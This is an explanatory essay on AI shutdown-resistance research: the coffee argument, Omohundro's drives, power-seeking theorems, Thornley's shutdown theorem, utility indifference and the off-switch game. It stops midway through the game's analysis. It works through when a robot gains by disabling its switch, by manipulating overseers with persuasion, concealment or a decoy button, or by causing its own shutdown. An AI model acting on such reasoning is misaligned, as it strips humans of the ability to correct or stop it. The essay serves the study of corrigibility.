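# From "You Can't Fetch the Coffee if You're Dead" to the Off-Switch Game

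## What does "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" claim, and where does it come from?

"You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" is a remark by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence. It summarizes what we may call the coffee argument, that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In 2016 Russell and three Berkeley colleagues modeled this problem as a small mathematical game between a human and a robot, the off-switch game, and worked out when the robot would leave its switch alone. Other researchers have since changed the game's assumptions to see whether the result holds.

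In the story behind the remark, somebody sends a robot to fetch coffee and gives it no other instruction. The robot is good at planning, so it considers how the errand could fail. The coffee machine might be empty, the lift might stick, or someone might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee. So although nobody gave it a wish to live, the robot has a reason to disable its off switch before it leaves, and perhaps a reason to stop anyone who might get in its way.

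### The argument in numbers

The robot can have a reason without feeling anything. People who make the argument usually have in mind a machine whose goal takes the form of a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes the machine is built to bring about. The coffee robot's utility function assigns 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not. A frightened visitor or a broken switch does not change the number.

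The robot cannot be sure how the errand will turn out, so it also needs *beliefs*, which here means probabilities between 0 and 1 for each possibility, adding up to 1. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.1 to someone pressing the switch on the way and 0.9 to nobody pressing it, and that nothing else can go wrong.

The *expected utility* of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If it disables the switch first, the coffee is certain to arrive and the expected utility is 1. The robot has a reason to disable the switch in the sense that doing so has the higher expected utility, and a machine that always takes the action with the highest expected utility will do it.

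The 0.1 was an invented figure, but the same reasoning works for any probability *p* of a press. Leaving the switch alone is worth 1 − *p* and disabling it is worth 1, so the robot gains *p* by disabling it, as long as doing so doesn't itself lower the robot's payoff. If the robot thinks a press very unlikely, the gain is very small but still above zero.

Suppose the robot sees a woman walk towards the switch. Out of 100 errands like this one, it expects that somebody will mean to press the switch on 10, and that on 8 of those the person will walk towards it. On the other 90 nobody means to press it, but on 9 of them somebody walks towards it anyway. The robot would therefore see someone walk towards the switch on 17 errands, and 8 of those end in a press. By Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, its probability of a press should rise from 0.1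 to 8/17, or about 0.47. Leaving the switch alone is now worth only 0.53, so the robot's reason for disabling it is nearly five times as strong as before.

Staying on is an *instrumental goal*, something an agent pursues only because it helps with another goal. Once this robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on and would let anyone switch it off, whereas a creature that valued survival for its own sake would still try to prevent that.

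These sums don't depend on coffee. A machine that is off usually can't earn the 1, whatever the task, so the argument is meant to apply generally.

### From Turing's power switch to Russell's robot

The British mathematician Alan Turing discussed switching off intelligent machines well before the coffee example appeared. His BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, given on 15 May 1951, mainly defended the view that a digital computer can reasonably be described as a brain. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) begins by quoting a passage from the talk in which Turing imagines machines that think more intelligently than people do. Even if we could keep them subservient, he says, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species.

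Turing worried about humanity's standing. He left open whether people could keep control by cutting the power, and he did not suggest that the machine would have a motive to stop them.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence (the attempt to build machines with abilities as broad as a person's), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. He chose the example because it looked harmless. Ron Arkin, an earlier speaker, had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by guessing that some of his listeners wished he were discussing chess machines, and Omohundro, in *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), replied that chess machines could do harm too. By a "drive" Omohundro meant a tendency that a system will show unless its designers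 specifically counteract it, and he listed drives to protect itself, to acquire resources and to use them efficiently.

A few years later, he applied the argument more directly to the off switch. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he observed that roboticists like to reassure nervous onlookers that "We can always unplug it!" For the chess robot, a future in which it is unplugged contains no chess and so has very low utility. Maximising expected utility therefore gives the robot an instrumental goal of preventing the unplugging. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying, it has a reason to kill him, because nothing in a utility function about chess penalises murder.

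By January 2016 Omohundro had reduced the argument to one sentence. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he says his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding it, but he recalls adults in his lecture audiences standing up, red in the face, to shout objections. He also reports critics who told him that the point held only for systems that had evolved, or only for emotional ones. He concedes that it does not apply to some goals, which he calls "perverse", such as a machine's goal of turning itself off. Careful statements of the coffee argument therefore say "almost any goal", though critics have disputed whether "almost any" is itself too generous.

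Russell's version was meant to answer the objection about evolved and emotional systems. Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, had raised a similar objection in a 2015 interview, which Business Insider published as *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*. He said there was "no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts" and that machines would not have destructive emotions unless engineers built them in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the interview for the view that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody explicitly programs it to preserve itself.

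That is a bit stronger than what LeCun said. He was listing misconceptions about machine emotions and did not mention switches. Defenders of the coffee argument can agree with everything he said about instincts. They argue that a robot without any instincts would still disable its switch, because doing so would help it complete its errand. If they are right, leaving self-preservation out of the program does not guarantee that the switch will work.

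Russell had already made the general point without the coffee example. In an undated set of slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he lists calculating pi, making paper clips and curing cancer as sample goals, and claims that for any primary goal, the odds of success improve if the machine ensures its own continued existence. The coffee robot was in print by June 2016, in Russell's *Scientific American* article for general readers, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* He writes that a machine with a purpose will behave as if it wished to preserve its own existence, because it "cannot achieve its original purpose if it is dead", even though humans do not build in this trait. A robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate people who might interfere.

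Russell paired the coffee argument with a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Wiener said that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere with, we had better be sure that we have given it the purpose we really want. Wiener treated our inability to interfere as something that might or might not be the case, but Russell argued that giving a capable machine a fixed purpose tends to cause it.

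This article contains the robot and the reasoning but not the famous sentence, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Russell among them, credit the sentence to it. A similar line appears in slides for another talk by Russell, *AI: The Story So Far*, which list reasons people give for not worrying about advanced AI. One is that we should simply not put in "human" goals like self-preservation. Russell answers that death isn't bad in itself, it's just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead. These slides are also undated, so it is unclear whether he first made the joke in print or in a talk.

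Russell (2017) gave the line its settled wording in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*. He told listeners that if they remembered one thing, it should be that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and he advised them to repeat it three times a day. He compared the coffee story to the plot of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the mission of the ship's computer, HAL, conflicts with the crew's aims. He also used the example of a real robot from his laboratory, a PR2 with a big red off switch on its back, and imagined it disabling the switch and then tasering the other customers in Starbucks. The slides for another Russell lecture present the line as a short proof in the robot's own voice. The robot reasons that it must bring the coffee, that it can't do so if it's dead, and that it must therefore get rid of its off switch.

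He used it again in his book *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, which brought the argument to a wide readership. The LessWrong forum post *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead* summarises the passage by saying that the goal of serving coffee contains an implicit subgoal of not being switched off.

### What the story leaves out

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called stories like this *intuition pumps*, meaning thought experiments built to draw out a particular intuition. Dennett did not mean the term as an insult, since a good pump can lead people to something true, but it does draw attention to how the story is set up. In this story, the errand is important because fetching coffee is so trivial that nobody can blame the robot's drastic measures on ambition or malice. The listener has to look for their source in the mere fact that the robot has a goal. Omohundro's harmless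 chess robot works in the same way.

Russell designed the story to isolate the robot's reasoning, and he says little about the human. In the Scientific American version, people appear only as possible interference. We don't learn who is at the switch or why she presses it. She could be the robot's owner, a stranger who dislikes robots, or a child. She might press it because the coffee machine is on fire, because she remembered that her guest drinks tea, or by accident. Most of us would want to know these details before saying whether the robot should have let her.

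The differences between these presses don't matter to the robot in the story, because each press leads to an outcome with utility 0, as a bolt of lightning would. The robot has beliefs about the lift, the coffee machine and the chance that somebody will stop it, but not about whether the coffee is worth fetching, because its utility function fixes the value of fetching it at 1. So when the woman walks towards the switch, the robot raises its probability of a press from 0.1 to 0.47 but learns nothing about whether the coffee is worth fetching.

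A different kind of robot might take a person moving towards the off switch as a sign that something is wrong with its plan. Russell proposed such a robot in the same 2016 article. Its only purpose would be to realise human values, but it would start out unsure what those values are. It could then benefit from being switched off, on the understanding that people reach for the switch to prevent something they would not want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the off-switch game around this robot and gave the human player a reason to press the switch.

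## Does the coffee argument hold as it stands?

Russell and his colleagues answered the coffee argument by changing the robot. Whether they needed to depends on how good the argument is about the original robot. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The robot takes whichever action has the highest expected utility.
2. Its goal is fixed and concerns only the outcome, here whether the coffee arrives.
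3. It understands that it will not deliver the coffee if someone switches it off.
4. It can do something about the switch.
5. Doing so costs it less than it gains.

It follows that the robot will act to avoid being switched off. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The slogan leaves out the premise about what the robot gives up by acting, which is the easiest one to quantify.

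### What it costs to disable a switch

Let *q* be the probability that somebody switches the robot off on the way. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, and disabling the switch reduces that value by *c*, perhaps because it takes time or the coffee arrives cold. Leaving the switch alone is worth 1 − *q*, as before, but disabling it is now worth only 1 − *c*. The robot therefore disables the switch only when *q* is greater than *c*.

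With *q* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.02, disabling the switch is worth 0.98 and leaving it alone is worth 0.9, so the robot disables it. With *c* = 0.2, disabling it is worth only 0.8, so the robot leaves it alone. But if this second robot sees the woman from our earlier example walk towards the switch, and *q* rises to 0.47, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.53 and the robot disables it. So a robot with a moderate *c* can leave the switch alone until somebody wants to turn the robot off, and then disable the switch.

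Russell has sometimes stated the argument as though the downsides of preventing shutdown did not matter. In a 2019 debate with LeCun, quoted in the forum post *Fetch The Coffee!*, he described a toy *Markov decision process*, a model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human has "some probability, however small" of switching it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the agent would necessarily press the button, and he called this a simple mathematical observation. He is right if pressing the button has no downside for the agent. If it has any, the agent will leave the button alone when the probability of shutdown is small enough.

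Trying to disable the switch can also backfire. *The Veto Variable* (Clark 2026), a recent restatement of the argument, adds a term for the chance that the attempt provokes people to step in. Suppose that trying to disable the switch lowers the robot's payoff by 0.02 and works nine times out of ten, and that the tenth time somebody notices and turns the robot off for good. The attempt is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.02 = 0.88, slightly less than the 0.9 the robot gets by doing nothing.

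This is only modestly reassuring, because a more capable robot would presumably find switches easier to get around and would get caught less often. Still, the numbers show that a robot can have a reason to resist without resisting, and several of the disputes below depend on that distinction.

### Does it hold for almost any goal?

The calculation covers one robot on one errand, whereas Omohundro and Russell made their claim about nearly all goals. In 2021 Alexander Turner and four colleagues tried to prove something of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their results before criticising them. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent can expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

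Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The definition subtracts R(s) because power should reflect only what the agent can still bring about. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

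For example, suppose a robot in a hallway can walk into any of three rooms and stay there. If each room's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the best of the three averages 0.75, so the hallway has power 0.75. A robot that is off stays in a single state forever, and a single draw averages 0.5, so being off has less power than standing in the hallway.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this pattern. If the futures open from one state include a copy of the futures open from another, the state with more futures has at least as much power on "most" reward functions, and moving towards it tends to be optimal. They count "most" over the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. For example, the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the off state and the three rooms in 24 orders, and the off state gets the 4 in six of them. A robot that cares mainly about where it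 ends up would choose to be off in those six cases and head for the hallway in the other eighteen.

Thorstad objects that the count depends on how we draw the map. Suppose we replace the off state with Dreamland, a set of connected states that the robot can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has six states and the house has three rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in two thirds of the orders, so by the same reasoning most robots will go there to count sheep. Turner's side could accept this, but then adding a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the whole problem. Or they could reply that a sensible robot would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike. But then the number of states was never a good guide to what a robot will value, and we can't infer much from it about the original off state either.

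Thorstad also objects that nobody assigns a robot's rewards by shuffling them. He gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping those numbers produces another value function, but that does not show that he came close to having it. Clark notes that Turner himself has since warned against treating results about optimal policies as results about trained systems.

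Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to close that gap in 2023 by considering agents that learn their goals in training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, and found new situations in which it would probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds the assumption implausible because it implies that training has no bearing on unfamiliar cases, so a model that would not steal a garden snake might still steal an albino one. I think he is right. The theorems still show that avoiding shutdown is not peculiar to coffee-fetching, but they do not establish how probable it is in a trained machine.

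The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts even the general tendency. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), he asks what we should expect of an agent with randomly selected basic desires. He finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later and towards keeping its present desires, but concludes that "we should not give better than even odds" to the agent promoting its own survival. He also argues that getting rid of people doesn't necessarily keep an agent's options open, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

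Clark replies that the coffee argument never needed random desires. Some goals require the robot to keep working until they are reached, and for those goals an early shutdown is a loss however the possible goals are distributed. This seems correct, but it limits the claim to goals of that kind. If the robot can order the coffee by telephone, it doesn't need to stay on after the call, and Clark leaves such goals out. Most jobs that people would give a robot probably do need it to keep running. Even so, Clark concedes to Gallow that we can't predict what the robot will do from the direction of an incentive without its strength, which is the reason for comparing *q* with *c*.

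A robot might also have more than one goal. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. A coffee robot with similar values would not kill the customers in the café. It is less clear that it would leave its off switch alone, since quietly disabling a switch need not hurt anyone.

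Clark argues this point most forcefully. A machine that correctly valued human welfare would have no reason to remove humanity, but it might still have a reason to manage the few people who can override it. If its goal adds up the welfare of eight billion people, the harm to ten misled overseers barely changes the total. He admits that the argument fails if welfare includes people having a real say over the machine, and that it does not matter where manipulation would not help the machine reach its goal.

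### Thornley's theorem

Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) contains the most careful formal version of the coffee argument, which does not assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Thornley asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise does its work well. In his basic setting, the agent can leave the button alone and expect a press with probability *g*. It can also try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to cause one, which raises it to *h*. The actions change nothing else, so interfering uses no resources.

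He assumes six things about the agent:

- Its ranking of two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- It works out what it would do at the next step and takes that into account now.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- It does not mind when probability shifts between prospects that it ranks as equal.
- If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
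- If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers it to be pressed will reliably try to cause the press. To illustrate the proof, suppose *f* = 0.02, *g* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.9. The agent then has a 0.98 chance of staying on if it tries to prevent the press, 0.9 if it leaves the button alone and 0.1 if it tries to cause a press. An agent that would rather stay on therefore tries to prevent the press, and one that would rather be off tries to cause it, which gives a 0.9 chance of a press. Thornley's result also covers a danger that the coffee story leaves out, a machine that tries to get itself switched off.

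The argument would not apply to an agent with no preference either way, so Thornley argues that a useful agent will seldom lack one. He imagines an agent that discovers from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long run. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with 4 facts and a long run with 3. It must then prefer a short run with 5 facts to that long run, and that long run to a short run with 3 or fewer. It can therefore be indifferent about at most six of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and has a preference about at least 30.

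He also shows why we should not rely on an agent to accept shutdown just because preventing it requires a sacrifice. A patient agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If it is indifferent between shutting down immediately and shutting down after discovering nothing, it will also give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering tomorrow's 101. More patient agents will give up more. People want robots that plan ahead, and in our calculation the coffee can be worth considerable trouble to such robots.

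### The way out through incomplete preferences

The argument about the 36 pairs also needs the agent's preferences to be *complete*, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may be unable to choose between a career as a surgeon and one as a violinist, and still be unable to choose if the surgeon's salary rises slightly. If they had ranked the two careers exactly equal, the raise would have decided it. Thornley calls this kind of indecision a preferential gap, and in the 2024 paper he mentions, as work in progress, the possibility of training agents to have such gaps.

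The version he has since developed, as Thorstad describes it, gives the agent preferences only between runs of the same length. A coffee robot of this kind would prefer two cups to one if both errands took ten minutes, or if both took an hour, but it would have no preference between a ten-minute errand and an hour-long one, however many cups each involved. Because a shutdown changes the length of the errand, the robot would lack the preference about the button that the theorem requires.

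Critics, including John Wentworth and David Lorell, worried that such agents would follow *dominated* strategies, ones that do worse than some available alternative whatever happens. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a forum post from a 2023 research programme, responds with several theorems. Thorstad makes a more practical objection to Thornley's plan, under which researchers train agents to choose at random among the available run lengths. If a two-step run offers one coin and a five-step run offers a thousand, the agent still takes each about half the time. He argues that this greatly reduces performance, which is true if the agent often faces such choices. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown, which Thorstad and Thornley dispute.

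### If somebody asks it to stop

Thorstad accepts Thornley's proof but asks how much follows from its conditions. He gives the example of his dog, who picks something up on a walk and would rather eat it than not. When Thorstad tells him to drop it, the dog then prefers to drop it, and does. The theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything, but a shutdown normally starts with a request.

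A request to stop could change the agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on will end badly, and it becomes part of the history the agent evaluates. An agent that cares what people want may not mind having interfered with the button on an ordinary day, but may mind very much having done so after someone told it to stop. That agent violates Thornley's assumption that attempts to interfere with the button don't matter in themselves, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

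Thorstad's agent behaves better because it cares about people's wishes, or at least treats them as evidence about how things will turn out, so its goal differs from the coffee robot's. Neither reason applies to the coffee robot, which takes a request to shut down only as a warning that someone is more likely to press the off switch.

Thorstad would say that this is his point, since he is asking whether we have grounds to expect machines so indifferent to us that they would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning. His dog, he says, "does not always do what I want, but he will not eat me". He is right to ask for more argument, and Thornley's theorem by itself does not provide it. But a dog that drops things on command has usually had some training, and the comparison assumes that we will manage something similar with machines. The conclusion of the coffee argument is also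 much weaker than the claim Thorstad denies, because a robot can disable its switch to finish an errand without causing a catastrophe.

### Would anyone build such a robot?

LeCun's 2015 remark about instincts did not address the coffee argument, but his 2019 reply to Russell was better. He said the example would matter only in a world where people could build superintelligent machines but were foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He can therefore accept that the conclusion follows from the premises while denying that anyone would build the robot they describe.

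*Fetch The Coffee!* makes a stronger version of this defence by distinguishing two machines that the story conflates. The first, a "Javan Roomba", is a wheeled cup-holder built for a single job. It could scald an ankle, but it has few options and nobody worries about it. The second, a "Promethean Servant", has had no special training for coffee and has to work out from general knowledge whose coffee is meant, how much to bring, whether to freeze it against spills, and why it should not go by way of Timbuktu. Russell's proof concerns something like the first machine, but people fear the second. The writer suggests it would be odd if the second machine answered all those questions as we would and then concluded that fetching the coffee was a success even if somebody died on the way.

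Thorstad offers a little evidence on the same side. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine itself a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise a bad reading of an instruction. It is weak evidence about what a model would do with a real opportunity, because a machine can correctly describe what people want without having that as its goal. A commenter on the forum post similarly replies that a servant whose actual objective is an imperfect stand-in for "satisfy requests" may fetch coffee well and still do terrible things to get more requests that are easy to satisfy.

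LeCun also relies on safeguards, and an obvious one is to train the robot not to touch its switch. But Thornley points out that a capable agent has many other ways to keep people from pressing a button. It could talk them out of it, hide what they would object to, build a decoy button, or get another machine to block the real one. We could train against each trick we think of, but we would not know whether the agent had learned a general aversion to resisting shutdown or just a list of forbidden tricks. Nor would we know whether the aversion was strong enough to hold when the agent had unusually much to gain. LeCun is probably right that nobody sensible would set out to build the coffee robot, but his argument also requires safeguards to be easy to get right, and he gives no reason to think they are.

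### Where the weight falls

The premises about understanding the switch and being able to affect it concern the machine's capabilities. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which fails both because it knows nothing about being shut down and could do nothing to stop it. These premises become more likely to hold as machines improve, and a robot that fails them is safe only while it lacks those capabilities. The premise about expected utility can be replaced with Thornley's weaker conditions, and the current proposal for escaping those is to give up complete preferences. The cost premise determines whether a reason to interfere leads to interference, and we cannot settle whether it holds by reasoning alone.

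The coffee argument depends mostly on the robot's goal being fixed and on an unstated assumption that an override won't correct the robot's mistakes. Clark calls an agent settled when it expects an override to correct neither its goal nor its own mistakes in pursuing that goal. Suppose a robot is quite sure it should fetch coffee but takes a wrong turn on 20 errands out of 100. The woman at the switch catches 15 of these, turns the robot off, points it the right way and turns it on again. She also ends 5 good errands by accident. The coffee arrives 75 + 15 = 90 times with her there and 80 times without her. This robot should leave its switch alone even if disabling it takes no effort, although it has no doubts about its goal.

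Russell's story excludes helpful presses of this kind, and without them the coffee argument holds whenever the robot loses little enough by interfering with the switch. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues still assumed that the robot maximizes expected utility and has access to the switch, but they dropped the assumption that it knows what the coffee is worth.

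## How was the story turned into a game?

Before Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues made the robot unsure of its goal, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had tried to solve the problem with a robot that was sure of it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), they asked how to build an agent that has no reason to resist correction, which they called *corrigible*. Such an agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and it does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety equipment, or at least reports the fault, and it keeps itself and anything it builds open to correction.

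To make the question manageable they studied an agent with a shutdown button, and looked for a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause one.
4. It gives the agent a reason to make sure that any machines it builds obey the button too.
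5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its ordinary goal.

The programmers regard the ordinary goal as a first draft that may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button at all.

### Paying the robot not to mind the button

The obvious approach, rewarding the robot for shutting down, can give it a reason to disable its button or to press the button itself. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1, that the probability of a press is 0.1, and that the robot gets a reward of *r* if it shuts down after a press. If *r* is 0, the robot is in the same position as Russell's and gains 0.1 by disabling the button. If *r* is 2, leaving the button alone is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, but a robot that presses its own button gets 2. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent will give up some of its ordinary goal to prevent a press if the reward is too low, or to cause one if it is too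 high. They point out that an agent that couldn't reach its own button might do something harmful so that its programmers would press it.

When *r* is 1, the robot expects a payoff of 1 whatever happens to the button, so it is indifferent. But the value of *r* that makes it indifferent depends on its prospects. If the robot then wins the lottery, it has much more to lose from a press, so the reward has to rise with its winnings.

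One of the four, Stuart Armstrong, had already worked out how to do this in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined an AI whose keepers have surrounded it with explosives, and a person in a room with a finger on the detonator. An AI planning to defect would have a reason to seize the detonator first. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function so that it values the explosion exactly as much as whatever it would otherwise have achieved. It would then have no reason to take the detonator, and would probably leave it alone, since a simpler plan is less likely to go wrong.

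Soares and colleagues adapted the method to the button. Call the ordinary goal U_N and the goal of shutting down U_S. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is U_N. If somebody does, it is U_S plus a compensating term:

f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

Here E[X | Y] means the average of X in the cases where Y happens, given what the agent has done so far. The first part of *f* adds the utility the agent would have expected had nobody pressed the button, and the second part subtracts the utility it expects from the shutdown itself. The agent's average utility after a press is therefore E[U_S | press] + *f*, which equals E[U_N | no press], its average utility without a press. The agent still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because *f* does not depend on what it does afterwards, so shutting down remains the better choice at that point.

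This agent won't sacrifice any of its ordinary goal to change the probability of a press or to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing the software for some construction machinery and could, with a little extra work, make the machines stop when somebody presses the button. It won't do the work, however little it takes. If the machines carry on after a press, the shutdown goes badly and U_S falls, but *f* rises by the same amount, so the agent loses nothing. The fourth condition therefore fails.

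Soares and colleagues found a stranger problem, which they illustrated with a coin toss. An agent gets a utility of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. It could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] would be 10, and the compensation would give the agent 10 after a press as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. In effect, it acts as if pressing the button after tails could prevent the coin from landing tails. This gives it a reason to get itself shut down, which the third condition was supposed to rule out.

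They concluded that nobody yet had a solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues read the result as showing that this method can at best produce a robot that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Researchers have since tried to repair the method. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that is supposed to meet an extended list of six conditions, but only under stated assumptions about the agent and its surroundings and with some physical precautions in its construction.

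Soares and colleagues also considered making the agent unsure of its utility function, but rejected the idea. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, thinking that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent is unsure what satisfies people, so it has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain only about which drug to use, not about whether the programmers wanted people drugged. A year later, Hadfield-Menell's group built their model on uncertainty anyway, but they made the robot uncertain about whether the human would want its action, and a press of the off switch is evidence about that.

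### From one decision-maker to two

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2021) that the paper had two origins. His group wanted to translate some of the ideas in *Corrigibility* into their own framework, and Russell, who was then giving talks about the risks of AI, kept meeting colleagues who thought people could always turn a machine off.

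*The Off Switch*, an undated set of talk slides by Hadfield-Menell, starts with a model in which only the robot makes decisions and the human is part of its environment. The robot can do its task with the switch disabled, do it with the switch working, or turn itself off. If the switch works, somebody presses it with a fixed probability, so the robot's expected reward lies between the reward for finishing the task and the reward for being off. Leaving the switch working is therefore never better than both other options. The robot disables the switch if finishing the task has the higher reward, and turns itself off if being off does. Hadfield-Menell concludes that for almost any reward function, the robot will be "either useless or dangerous".

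He traces this to the designer's situation. She builds an off switch because she does not yet know whether she will want to use it, but a fixed reward function makes her decide in advance whether the robot should prefer to be on or off. The abstract of a related talk, on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls an agent *functional* if it can perform non-trivial tasks. A robot that turns itself off at once is trivially corrigible but not functional.

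His solution was to make the human a second player. In an *assistance game*, a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what that payoff is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) credits Alan Fern and his colleagues with introducing such games. The formal definition in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) includes the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, a rule for how actions change the state, and a discount factor for later rewards. It also includes a set of possible goals θ and a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) that depends on the state, both players' actions and the actual goal. Only the human observes θ, but both players know how probable each θ was at the start. The goal can be almost anything. In a coding example from *AssistanceZero*, θ is a set of tests that the finished program should pass.

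Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues called their version *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. If a robot watched a woman get up, wash her face and get a coffee, and then naively maximised the reward function it had inferred, it would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In the cooperative version, Hadfield-Menell told Filan, the robot makes the coffee while she washes her face, so the coffee is ready for her.

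### The rules

The off-switch game is an assistance game with only one round and a single number as the hidden goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues posted the paper in November 2016 and presented it the next year at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which leaves out nearly everything about real conflicts but has still helped people think about them. The two players can represent one woman and one robot or, at the extreme, the human race and all AI systems.

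The robot has a plan, such as fetching coffee, and U is the value of that plan to the human. U can be negative, since she may have given up caffeine. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, set out the order of play by adding a player called Nature, a standard device for representing chance:

1. Nature picks U. The human sees it, and the robot does not.
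2. The robot acts on the plan (written *a*), asks the human first (*w(a)*) or switches itself off (*s*).
3. If the robot asked, the human either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off.

Both players then receive the same payoff:

| Robot's move | She would say yes | She would say no |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Ask | U | 0 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

In the rows for acting and switching off, her opinion makes no difference because the robot does not consult her. Acting covers every way of preventing her from using the switch, so the game treats cutting a wire the same as locking her out of the room. Neither reduces the robot's payoff, whereas in our earlier calculation disabling the switch reduced the value of the coffee by *c*. The authors mention such a reduction as one of several possible complications.

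Filan asked why the robot gets to decide whether the human can turn it off. Hadfield-Menell replied that he and his coauthors wanted to measure the robot's incentive to bypass oversight, which they could only do if bypassing it was one of the robot's options.

The robot does not know U, but it has a belief about it, a probability for each possible value. The paper assumes for now that these probabilities match the ones Nature uses. It also assumes that the human cannot write down her utility function correctly and give it to the robot, which is a fair description of most people giving a complicated machine an objective.

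### The incentive to defer

The robot also needs some idea of how the human will answer. The paper describes her behaviour with a policy π, where π(U) is the probability that she lets the plan go ahead when its value to her is U. If she never makes a mistake, π is 1 for every good plan and 0 for every bad one, but the formula below works for any policy.

If the robot asks, it receives U when she says yes and 0 when she says no, so its expected payoff is the average of π(U) × U. If it doesn't ask, the best it can do is the larger of E[U], for acting, and 0, for switching off. The *incentive to defer* is the difference:

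Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot should ask if Δ is positive and should not if Δ is negative.

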